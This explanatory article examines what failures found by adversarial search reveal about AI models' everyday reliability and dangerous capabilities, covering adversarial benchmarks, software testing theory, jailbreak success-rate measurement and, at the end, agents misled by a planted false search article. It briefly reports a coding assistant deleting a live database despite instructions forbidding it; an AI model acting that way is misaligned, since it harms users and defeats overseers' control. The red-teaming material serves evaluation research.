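# What adversarially found failures show about AI reliability in use and about dangerous capabilities

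## What is an adversarially found failure, and what is it used to estimate?

An adversarially found failure is a wrong or unwanted output from an AI model, found by a person or program searching for inputs likely to make the model fail. The models are mostly large language models, which reply to text with text and, when connected to tools, carry out computer tasks as agents. Developers, government institutes and academics test them. A search for failures is aimed at a particular model and keeps the inputs that make it fail, whereas an ordinary test, or benchmark, is a fixed list of tasks usually written without a particular model in mind.

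Evaluators use the failures they collect to estimate how often the model will err in everyday use, and the most it could do for someone in a hazardous field, such as breaking into computer systems or working with pathogens. A single wrong answer can be relevant to both estimates, and it is easy to read too much into it for either one.

### How people and programs search

The simplest method is to reward people for making a model fail. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which writers interact with the model in real time, generally with an incentive to find its mistakes, and the finished test consists almost entirely of those mistakes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to build a test of expert academic knowledge. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that leading models would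 get wrong, and about 13,000 succeeded. The best model of early 2025 scored 8%, which the paper calls low "partially by design". By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The 8% did not measure how much the models of early 2025 knew. Bowman argues that if a model makes any errors at all, someone can build a test out of those errors, and the model will score zero on it. People who label language data often disagree on matters of judgment, so a test-maker could also give a careful human a zero by picking only the questions on which the other labelers outvoted that person. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, had already complained that adversarial collection guarantees poor scores from current models while obscuring the abilities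 a benchmark should measure.

Another method starts from a problem that the model already solves and changes it slightly. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned grade-school word problems into templates and swapped the names and numbers. When they also added a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer, accuracy fell by up to 65%. They hypothesized that language models "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning". The result became famous, and it is a good test case for what conclusions this kind of failure can support.

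Programs can also search for failures. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for the internet topics that are hardest for a model. The program can learn how hard a topic is only by drawing questions from it and scoring the model's answers. It mostly returns to the topics that have looked hardest so far, and occasionally tries another at random. It found the hardest topics after exploring 6% of the topics available.

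*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a search run entirely by a model. This "scientist" model invents a family of tasks, checks how easily the model under test solves them, adjusts the difficulty and discards proposals too close to old ones. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to reverse a sentence, capitalize its words and replace "dog" with "cat", the opposite of what most people would have guessed. The program records consistent successes as well as consistent failures, so it is less one-sided than a search for errors alone. Human reviewers judged about 8% of the tasks unclear or invalid.

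Adaptive search finds weaknesses that a fixed list of tests misses. *CART* (2026) compares the two on several models, and the largest gaps appear where a test's original wording produced almost no failures. According to the paper, the share of its program's tests that target a weakness does not estimate how common that weakness is in the world.

### Frequency in use

For a user, a reliable model is one that rarely fails. How often it fails depends on the usage distribution, which is how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. Software engineers call this the operational profile. The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from the usage distribution produces a failure. The same model can have different failure rates at a school that uses it for homework help and a law firm that uses it to summarize contracts, because they send it different inputs.

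Failures also tend to cluster. A failure region is a set of inputs on which the system fails and would stop failing after a single fix. For example, a system might fail on every word problem that mentions a price the buyer does not pay. A search that reaches a failure region can return hundreds of examples of the same defect.

The hit rate (called the detection rate in the software literature) is the share of a search's test inputs that produce a failure. It depends on the search as much as on the model. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) had one model rewrite maths problems up to 20 times each, stopping when the model DeepSeek V3 got the problem wrong. This produced failures on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had originally solved, or 35%. But V3 answered the other 1,044 correctly on all 20 tries, so the hit rate per input tried was under 3%. The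 researchers then took three irrelevant sentences from the successful attacks and added them to 225 newly sampled problems. DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, failed on 4.5% of these, compared with its usual 1.5%, counting a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. One of the three sentences, used alone, made no difference to R1. None of these figures is a failure rate in use, because users rarely add sentences like these, such as a remark about how long cats sleep, to maths questions.

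Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" more broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they ask whether an agent behaves the same way from run to run, copes with small disturbances, can predict when it is likely to be wrong and keeps its failures mild. They leave out attacks and test everyday disturbances, such as a rephrased request, a tool that times out or a database that returns its fields in another order. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They note that a weaker system can be dependable within its limits while a very capable one is unreliable.

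### The best a model can do

A model's dangerous capability is the best performance anyone can get out of it in a hazardous field. Its average performance in ordinary use matters little here, because someone who wants working attack code needs only one good answer and can discard the rest.

Elicitation is the work of getting that best performance, through prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts or further training. An evaluator with two weeks and a simple setup will usually get less than a determined team with six months. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test recorded and the performance that better elicitation would obtain. Part of it can come from the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write on one task before the test stops it. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

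Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next. The elicitation probability is the probability that a given query produces a specified behaviour. If it is one in a thousand, ten trials will almost certainly not produce the behaviour, but a person who repeats the query several thousand times will probably get it at least once.

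A success is therefore stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. A genuine success shows that the model can reach at least that level. It is much harder to establish a level the model does not exceed, because someone else might have succeeded where one tester failed. METR, an organization that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, says in its guidelines on elicitation (2024) that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tools might achieve.

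Definitions of capability differ on whether a behaviour must survive minor changes of wording to count. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires that it does. It also separates latent capabilities, which steering or prompting can bring out, from absent ones, which require further training. Requiring robustness makes sense for a product, but it is too strict for assessing danger, because a person with bad intentions can choose the one wording that works.

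### One irrelevant sentence

Suppose an evaluator gives a model this problem: "A bakery packs 144 rolls into boxes of 12 and sells each box for $9. How much does it take in if it sells every box?" The model correctly answers $108. The evaluator then adds the sentence "The bakery across the street packs its rolls in boxes of 8", and the model answers $162 because it has used the other bakery's box size.

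To judge from this failure whether the model is unreliable in use, the evaluator would need to know how often users' questions contain a stray number of this sort, and how often it causes the model to answer wrongly. If one question in 50 contains one, and it causes a wrong answer in a tenth of those, stray numbers cause one error in every 500 questions. Whether that matters depends on what people do with the answers. *DAGGER* (2026), a study of maths problems in Bangla, says that real problems naturally contain irrelevant details, but its counts suggest how far a test can exaggerate them. Its training problems had an average of 0.21 such details each, and its altered test problems had 2.7. Customers' messages may well be messier than textbook problems, so someone would have to check how often they contain such details.

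The model solved the problem a moment earlier, so the wrong answer does not show that it cannot do this kind of arithmetic. At most, the model cannot do it when something distracts it, and even that would take more than one wrong answer to establish. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible causes of a single failed item, including a random slip, ambiguous wording and a program that misreads the answer, and calls such a failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The evaluator would have to repeat the question, rephrase it, vary the numbers, and tell the model that some details may not matter. If the model still answered wrongly, there would be some evidence of a limit, for that kind of input and that amount of effort.

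A failure may also be an artifact failure, which is caused by the test (its wording, limits, tools or grading) and not by a lack of ability. METR calls this a "spurious" failure. Its guidelines class failures caused by ambiguous instructions as spurious and losing track of the goal as a "real" failure, so the class of the bakery error depends on how clear the added sentence was. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) describes an earlier example, a problem in which Kim plants 80 cherry pits and her mother plants potatoes. Once the mother is mentioned, "she" in the rest of the problem could refer to either of them, so the researchers had to reword the question.

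The well-known result of Mirzadeh and colleagues seems to have had this problem. They did not release their problems with irrelevant clauses, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun from March 2026, used new ones written by a model. The rerun reproduced the large drops at first. Two other checks by models then removed every clause that a sensible reader might take into account, such as a remark that the bags used to hold a different weight. The stricter check kept 117 of 945 problems and the looser one about a third. On either set, no model's drop was distinguishable from zero. This included GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 paper, so progress since 2024 cannot be the whole explanation. With only 117 problems, though, a drop of a few points could go undetected. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, a statistical reanalysis, found that the drops from changed names and numbers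 were often weak too.

Irrelevant text still distracts some models. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested a small reasoning model on simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant text added and found that its wrong answers were associated with unusually high attention to that text. This is evidence about how small models handle certain inputs, but it falls far short of showing that language models cannot reason.

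### What the mistakes cost

Overrating an AI system's everyday reliability causes harm when people use the system. Rabanser and colleagues note that Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Evaluators can overrate reliability if they dismiss every failure as the result of a trick input that no customer would type.

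People underrate danger when they do the opposite and take each failure at face value. A developer that takes repeated failures to mean a model lacks a dangerous ability may release it with weak safeguards, and someone more patient may then find the ability. Bowman, writing about language research in general, calls understating what systems can do "underclaiming". He argues that it leaves people unprepared for the effects of more capable systems and makes critics less credible to companies that can see the product working. He recommends that anyone who reports a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

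A cautious evaluator should therefore count a doubtful failure as a failure when estimating reliability, but lean towards discounting it when estimating dangerous capabilities. METR's guidelines even allow evaluators to count a run as a success if only a spurious failure prevented it from succeeding. METR says the guidelines are based on experience and "reasoned guesses", and acknowledges on its resource page that misclassified failures can make the estimate too high or too low.

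Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on what is being estimated. The newsletter The Batch reported in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* that the model declined 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and that its standing dropped sharply on benchmarks where graders scored refusals as failures. If the model refuses a harmless question from a chemist using the product, that refusal belongs in the failure rate. But an evaluator who wants to know what the model could do once someone got past its safeguards can't treat the same refusal as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

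## Why does the number of failures found by search not give a failure rate?

Testers can make a customer-service model fail on half of the inputs they try while its customers get one wrong answer in a thousand, because testers and customers send it different inputs. The search's hit rate weights each failing input by how often the testers try it, while the failure rate in use weights it by how often users send it. These frequencies can be unrelated, so the hit rate alone does not give the failure rate.

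In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared two ways of testing ordinary software. In what they called debug testing, testers look for failures so that programmers can fix them. In operational testing, testers draw inputs at random from the usage distribution and see whether the program fails. Earlier studies had mostly compared how likely each approach was to find any failure. Frankl and colleagues compared how reliable the program was after programmers had fixed everything the tests exposed.

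### The model

Let Q(t) be the probability that a user's next input is t. The failure rate is the sum of Q(t) over all inputs that make the program fail. A program with failure rate θ has a probability of (1 − θ)ᴺ of running N times without failing. For a failure rate of 0.001 and a thousand uses, that probability is 37%.

Frankl and colleagues then sort the failing inputs into failure regions. They prefer this to counting "faults", because two teams debugging the same program may make different changes and so report different numbers of faults.

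Region i has a failure rate qᵢ, which is the probability that a user's input lands in it, and a hit rate dᵢ, which is the probability that one of the search's tests does. The chance that T independent tests all miss the region is (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ. If they all miss, the region survives and still adds qᵢ to the failure rate. If any test lands in it, programmers repair it and it adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ, and adding up the regions gives the expected failure rate after T tests and the fixes that follow:

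- after search: Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ
- after sampling from use: Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵀ

The sampling formula uses qᵢ instead of dᵢ because a sampled test falls in a region exactly as often as a user's input does.

With one region, search does better whenever its hit rate d exceeds the failure rate q. If the budget allows fewer search tests than sampled tests, and both rates are small, d times the number of search tests must exceed q times the number of sampled tests. With many regions, search is sure to do better if its hit rate exceeds the failure rate in every region. Frankl and colleagues suspect that testers' faith in search usually rests on this assumption, which they call very strong.

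The model also assumes that regions don't overlap, that testers notice every failure, that every fix works and breaks nothing else, and that all failures are equally bad. Language models don't meet all of these assumptions. The same input may cause a failure on some attempts and not on others, but the formulas still hold if qᵢ and dᵢ stand for the probability of both landing in the region and getting a failure. Repairs are a bigger problem, because retraining a language model on its failures may leave part of a region in place or cause new failures elsewhere. The formulas therefore describe an idealized repair process. The gap between the hit rate and the failure rate doesn't depend on the assumptions about fixes, because it exists before anyone repairs anything.

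### Fifty oddities and a common question

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers. One message in a thousand is about returning a gift, and the model always gets the deadline wrong. It also fails on 50 kinds of odd message, such as questions spelled backwards or written in a mixture of alphabets, and each kind turns up once in a hundred million messages. The testers, who have read about such tricks, spend 1% of their tests on each kind and ask about gift returns once in 100,000 tests.

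Half of their tests fail (50 × 1%), but the real failure rate is 10⁻³ + 50 × 10⁻⁸, or about 0.1%. Using the share of failed tests as the failure rate would overstate it by a factor of 500. The table compares 500 tests of this kind with 500 messages sampled from real use, assuming that the shop fixes whatever fails.

| | Search | Sampling from use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests that fail at the start | 50% | 0.1% |
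| Expected number of oddities fixed | 49.7 of 50 | almost none |
| Chance of finding the gift-return error | 0.5% | 39% |
| Expected failure rate afterwards | 9.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.07 × 10⁻⁴ |

The testers have prompted about 50 repairs, and their hit rate has dropped from 50% to roughly 0.3%. But those repairs removed only about one two-thousandth of the failure rate, too little for customers to notice. Sampling 500 messages has a 61% chance of finding no failures, which would leave the failure rate unchanged. The other 39% of the time, it removes nearly the whole problem. The table's figure for sampling is the average of these two outcomes.

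A test chosen by search is more likely to expose a failure than one chosen by sampling, but the failures come from inputs that users hardly ever give. Frankl and colleagues call this sort of situation the "debugger's nightmare", in which debugging goes on "with apparent success, but really does no good at all".

The hit rate would be 50% whether gift returns made up one message in ten or one in a million, but the failure rate would be 10% in the first case and 0.00015% in the second. Someone who knows only the hit rate can't tell which of these failure rates a shop has.

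A search that finds no failures also doesn't show how often users will see them, unless there is some reason to think its tests resemble what users send. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that finding no failures in safety tests puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, because all the failures might come from inputs that the tests almost never include and users send nearly all the time. Kaur also compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble what real attackers type.

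The failures found by a search set a floor on the failure rate, equal to the combined frequency of those failing inputs in real use. In the shop example, a search that had found all 50 oddities would put this floor at 5 × 10⁻⁷, far below the true rate of 10⁻³. Testers who know how often users send each kind of input can sometimes get a better estimate by reweighting the search's results, but a list of failures doesn't include those frequencies.

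### When search leaves the system more reliable

Frankl and colleagues also constructed a case in which search does better, at least for a while. A program has 20 failure regions, the largest with a failure rate of 0.001 and the other 19 with 0.0001 each, so it initially fails on 0.29% of uses. The testers divide the possible inputs into 20 groups, with one region in each, and divide their tests equally among the groups. A test in the group with the largest region has a 5% chance of hitting that region, while a test in any other group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the region there.

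| Tests run | Expected failure rate after search | Expected failure rate after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.226% | 0.250% |
| about 1,318 | 0.193% | 0.193% |
| 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

After 400 tests, search is slightly less likely than sampling to have found any failure (64% against 69%), but it still produces the more reliable program, because whatever it finds is almost certainly the largest failure region. By 10,000 tests, search has removed the largest region but usually none of the other 19, while sampling has removed most of them. Testers would do better to switch from search to sampling at some point, but the best time to switch depends on the regions they haven't found yet. Frankl and colleagues admit that the example looks contrived and that they had to adjust the numbers carefully to get it.

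Their calculations suggest how to aim a search. If testers have a fixed total hit rate to divide among the regions, they gain nothing by making a smaller region easier to hit than a larger one. If they can run only one test, they should assign the whole hit rate to the region users reach most often. As the number of tests grows, the best division gets closer to an even one. This is little help to testers who don't know which regions are large.

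Even testers with excellent intuition about where a program fails can do worse than random sampling at reaching a reliability target. In another of the paper's examples, a program fails on 1.5% of uses, with one big region accounting for 1% and five small ones for 0.1% each. The target is a failure rate of 1% or less, so the testers must find either the big region or all five small ones. They have six tests and aim one at each region. Their intuition about the small regions gives each of those tests a 50% chance of hitting its region, but the test aimed at the big region has a 1% chance.

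This search finds at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for six inputs sampled from use. But it reaches the target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for sampling, because each sampled input is a chance to hit the big region and the search has only one chance. The search leaves the program slightly more reliable on average (a 1.24% failure rate against 1.44%), so the choice depends on whether the developer cares about the average or about meeting the target.

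Sampling ordinary use is unlikely to find failures in a very reliable system. If users hit a failure once in ten million uses, a sample of 10,000 uses has a 0.1% chance of containing one. Frankl and colleagues conclude that search is then the only method with some hope of improving the system further, though it may well find only failures too rare to be worth fixing. Search also can't prove how reliable the system has become, because testers don't know which kinds of input their search tends to miss. Proving that would take an infeasible amount of operational testing.

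*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), a paper on testing neural networks, mentions two other reasons to search for failures. Some people believe software should be correct in every context, and developers often lack a precise usage distribution. A company about to release a general-purpose model usually lacks one because it can't know in advance everything people will ask.

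In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues accept that searching for failures is useful. But they warn that testers who ignore how often inputs occur in use may spend their effort on adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a network gets them wrong) that are unrealistic or very rare. They propose searching for "operational" adversarial examples, which are relatively likely to occur in use. They offer only an initial design for such a search, so the case for it rests mostly on the kind of reasoning above.

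### Same model, different hit rates

A region's hit rate depends on the search, so a different searcher will get a different rate. The *CART* experiments measured how much the rate varies by testing one target, Kimi K2.6, with every combination of seven "challenger" models and seven "judge" models. The challenger writes the tests, the judge decides whether the target failed, and the program uses the verdicts to choose what to try next.

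Kimi's measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0% across 49 runs, each with a different pairing of a challenger, which wrote the tests, and a judge, which scored the answers. When the same seven judges scored Kimi's answers to a fixed list of prompts, the rate ranged from 0 to 5.5%. The choice of challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation among the 49 runs, and the choice of judge for 5.6%. Kimi failed an average of 58% of the tests written by GPT-5.5 and 13% of those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rest of the variation came from particular pairings and from chance, which the researchers could not separate because they ran each pairing once.

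Running more tests does not bring these figures together. The researchers tracked the GPT-5.5 runs up to 285 tests each and found that the running failure rate changed by at most 1.5 percentage points over the last 60. But it had settled at 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and at 77.0% with Gemini. The measurement is stable, as the researchers conclude from the flat curves, but it reflects the result of one model searching for another's weaknesses under the guidance of a third.

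The program tends to return to categories of risk where it has already found failures. Before most tests, it draws a random number for each category, from a distribution that shifts upwards as the category produces more failures, and tests the category with the highest number. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered every category once and found nothing. The 13th found a problem, and 58 of the 87 tests after the first 12 went to the two weakest categories. The number of failures found therefore depends heavily on where the program searched after its early finds, which is one reason the researchers don't offer it as an estimate of failures in deployment.

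How evaluators count successes can matter as much as how they search. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined the "attack success rate", which evaluators use to report how often attackers get a model to comply with harmful requests. Many studies count a request as a success if any of K attempts works. If each attempt works independently with probability p, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A request with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

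In one published comparison, an attack method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the researchers had picked the best of 392 responses for the first and taken a single response for the second. When Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at most settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the replies became more random. On another set of 160 requests, repeating each one 50 times with no attack succeeded at least once for 83% of them.

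Errors by the judge can also create differences between systems' reported success rates. In an example from the same paper, two systems both comply with half of the harmful requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It reports 46% for one system because it mistakes compliance for refusal more often than the reverse, and 60% for the other because it mostly makes the opposite mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) as an "existence proof" that a system can misbehave, but they object to treating the success rate as a measurement without saying what it measures.

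Kaur argues that a harm rate depends on the search procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method as well as on the model. A high success rate may not help to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. If a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones (Kaur's illustrative figures), a success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it succeeds against 85% of safe models instead, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.06. Evaluators therefore need to try the same search on models they already know to be safe or unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build reference models with a known capability but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

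### Tests made from a model's errors

Some test-makers keep only the items that the model failed. Its failure rate on the finished test is then 100% by construction, which is the guaranteed score of zero that Bowman warned about.

Suppose one model gets a tenth of all questions wrong and another gets one in 10,000 wrong. To collect 1,000 errors from each by drawing questions at random, researchers would need about 10,000 questions for the weaker model and ten million for the stronger one. Each model would then score zero on a test made from its own errors. The scores don't show the thousandfold difference in error rates because they leave out how many questions the researchers drew to find those errors.

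Bowman expects a test built to defeat one model to give very low scores to any sufficiently similar model too, regardless of its ability. He found researchers drawing general conclusions from such scores without mentioning how the test was made. For example, Adversarial NLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, using examples that people wrote to try to defeat particular models. Some researchers had cited results on it as evidence that language models ignore negation.

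In practice the score is often slightly above zero. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues accepted an exact-answer question only if every model they tried it on, including GPT-4o and o1, got it wrong. They could accept a multiple-choice question that one model got right, to allow for lucky guesses. The same models could still get some of the accepted questions right later, because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. A model can therefore score slightly above zero on a test like this without having improved.

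### Ranking models

A hard test given to every model might still rank the better ones higher, even if the scores themselves mean little. Bowman treats this as a separate issue, and he helped test it in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The study used four existing language tests and 18 models, with each model serving in turn as the "adversary". An algorithm trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the questions and removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right. The researchers then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

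The filtered tests were harder for almost every model, and stronger adversaries generally made them harder still. On one test of sentence inference, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary filtered it. The models' ranking also depended on which one was the adversary. Apart from the weakest models, which could not drop any further, the model used as the adversary usually dropped several places and never rose.

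Part of the change in ranking may be noise. On the two inference tests, filtering with strong adversaries left the models' scores within about ten points of each other and not far above guessing, so a few answers could change a model's rank. On the two multiple-choice tests, where scores stayed well above guessing, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order. Phang and colleagues also found that, on the inference tests, the filter kept an unusually large share of the questions on which human labelers had disagreed, so the ranking there depends partly on which models agree with contested labels. None of this explains why the adversary itself drops in rank, which looks like a real bias against that model.

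There is less evidence about questions that people write to defeat a model, because the researchers had only two such collections. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, people wrote questions to defeat the model RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance on them. Stronger models still did relatively well.

Attacking several models at once seems to help. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a safety benchmark built this way and reports no significant bias against the families of the models it used. When the researchers rebuilt the benchmark without any of the original prompts, the two rankings of ten models had a correlation of 0.82, which corresponds to about 4 of the 45 pairs of models switching order. Both versions came from the same procedure, so their agreement shows that the procedure gives a repeatable ranking, but it doesn't show whether the models would fail in that order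 in everyday use.

Many recent benchmarks use a panel of models to select questions. According to *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026), their makers drop questions that at least a set number of these models answer correctly. The paper also describes a related experiment by Zheng and Yang, who kept the questions that behaved most similarly across model families. The overall ranking stayed much the same, but nearly tied models from different families swapped places more often than they did with randomly chosen questions. It seems reasonable to trust a large gap between two models that were not used to select the questions, and to ignore a small one.

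Even a large gap between two models' hit rates may reflect failures that customers rarely meet. Suppose a rival model handles all 50 of the shop's oddities but gets the gift-returns question wrong, along with a second question that customers ask just as often and testers try just as rarely. The testers' hit rate would fall from 50% to 0.002%, but the shop's customers would get twice as many wrong answers. Comparing the test results with real traffic, as OpenAI has done, could reveal that the rival is worse for customers.

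## When do failures found by search predict errors in real use?

A failure found by search is more likely to matter to users if it lies close to inputs they send, if its trigger also occurs in ordinary use, or if someone outside the company is also searching for failures. Evidence supports each of these, but there are exceptions large enough to mislead a developer who measures nothing else.

### Failures close to ordinary inputs

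Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that say what a photograph shows. In 2014 researchers reported that changing a photograph very slightly could make a classifier mislabel it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that these mistakes are the closest cases to the original photograph of the ordinary errors classifiers make on pictures with random noise, rather than isolated flaws that matter only to attackers.

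A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Each small colour picture in the test collection CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Ford and colleagues added random noise to each number, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and measured the share μ of noisy copies that the classifier got wrong.

Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the original picture and lies at distance d from it. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across, and that part also has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. So μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Rearranging gives the distance to the nearest error:

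d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

In one example, noise of size σ = 0.05 made the classifier wrong on about 1.7% of noisy copies of an input. If the boundary of the error region were flat, that rate would put the nearest error about 0.106 from the original (0.05 × 2.12, since Φ⁻¹(0.017) ≈ −2.12). An attack program found an error at 0.12. A typical noisy copy is much further from the original, at σ√3072, or about 2.77. The attack's change was far smaller than that, but it had found the near side of a region that random noise was already hitting about once in 60 tries.

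The example was fairly typical. For several classifiers, Ford and colleagues compared the amount of noise that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error they could find. For most pictures, the relationship was close to what a flat boundary would predict. An error found very close to an ordinary picture was therefore a fair sign that these classifiers would also make errors without an attacker.

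The formula is exact only for a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers error regions of any shape, but it bounds distances from the noisy copies, not from the original picture. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). In the example, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.106 of an error.

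The original picture could still be far from any error. For example, a classifier that is right everywhere within 2.85 of the picture and wrong everywhere beyond would get about 1.7% of the noisy copies wrong. A typical noisy copy would be within 0.08 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the nearest error to the original would be 2.85 away, about 27 times as far as it would be with a flat boundary.

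An evaluator who has found a failure also needs to infer the error rate from the failure's distance, which the theorem doesn't allow. If the boundary were flat, the evaluator could invert the formula, and the error at 0.12 would imply an error rate of Φ(−2.4), or 0.8%. That is half the true rate, which is reasonably close for an estimate from a single failure. But if the failure were a tiny isolated pocket, random noise would almost never hit it, and the error rate would be near zero even though the distance was the same.

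Ford and colleagues found a classifier of handwritten digits for which the size of the alteration needed to cause an error was a bad guide to accuracy on noisy images. It had been trained to resist small alterations, and it did. But when random noise was added to the images, it read 78% of digits correctly, compared with 97% for an ordinary classifier. With random specks, it read 27.5%, compared with 81%. An evaluator who chose between the two by how hard they were to attack would have picked the one that was less accurate on noisy scans.

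Users send new photographs, taken in different places with different cameras, not images with random noise added. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether resistance to artificial changes carried over to natural ones in 204 classifiers built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Classifiers that scored higher on the original ImageNet test also scored higher on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected to reproduce it. The relationship was almost perfect, so a raw score on the new set mostly reflects general accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how much a classifier beat the score that its original accuracy predicted, which they call effective robustness. Among classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness on the new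 photographs had a correlation of 0.24 with resistance to artificial damage, such as blur and simulated fog, and −0.05 with resistance to attacks. Resistance to attacks therefore did not help predict which of these classifiers would do better than expected on the new photographs.

Neighbouring frames of a video were a partial exception. They look almost identical to a person but can get different labels from a classifier. The test scored each classifier on the frame it handled worst within ten frames either side of a chosen one. Classifiers trained against attacks beat their predicted scores by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one collection of videos and 4.9 on another. This fits the idea that closeness matters, since the changes between frames are small, like an attacker's. But training against attacks had also made the classifiers less accurate in general. Those built on ResNet-50,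 a common design, still did worse on these frames than the version without this training, by 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second.

Closeness doesn't explain every exception. One classifier trained against attacks beat its predicted score by 22.7 points on a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar objects, which are nothing like slightly altered photographs. Taori and colleagues also found that errors under some artificial changes, such as brightness and blur, correlated with natural errors more strongly than errors under others did, though training a classifier on those changes barely improved its accuracy on new photographs.

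A later thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), repeats the conclusion that artificial robustness doesn't necessarily imply natural robustness. Taori and colleagues cite a similar result for language, where a model's resistance to artificial changes of single words was mostly unrelated to its resistance to natural ones. All of these systems are old and much weaker than current models, so the correlations may have changed. The warning about method still seems sound, because small artificial changes don't necessarily resemble the changes users make.

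Searching only among real inputs doesn't help enough either. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs from sites such as Flickr, selected because one ResNet-50 classifier got them wrong. Classifiers less accurate than that ResNet-50 on ordinary tests scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate classifiers, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary tests came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. So using real photographs did not remove the distortion that comes from building a test out of one model's errors.

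### Triggers that turn up in ordinary use

Some failures have a trigger that an evaluator can name, such as a stray number in a maths question. The evaluator needs to know how much damage the trigger does and how often it appears in real use.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, measured the damage done by one trigger, a false article at the top of the search results. They had GPT-5 write four miniature internets, a total of 15,476 articles about invented laws, companies and events. AI agents then had to answer 587 questions by searching and reading these articles. Because the content was fictional, the models couldn't answer from memory, and the researchers threw out questions that GPT-5 could often guess without searching.

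Each agent attempted every question ten times in the normal version of its world and ten times with one extra article at the top of its first search results. One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four independent articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The extra article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that did not exist, and dismissed $2.5 million as a common mistake taken from an early draft of the law.

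| Model | Correct normally | Correct with the false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

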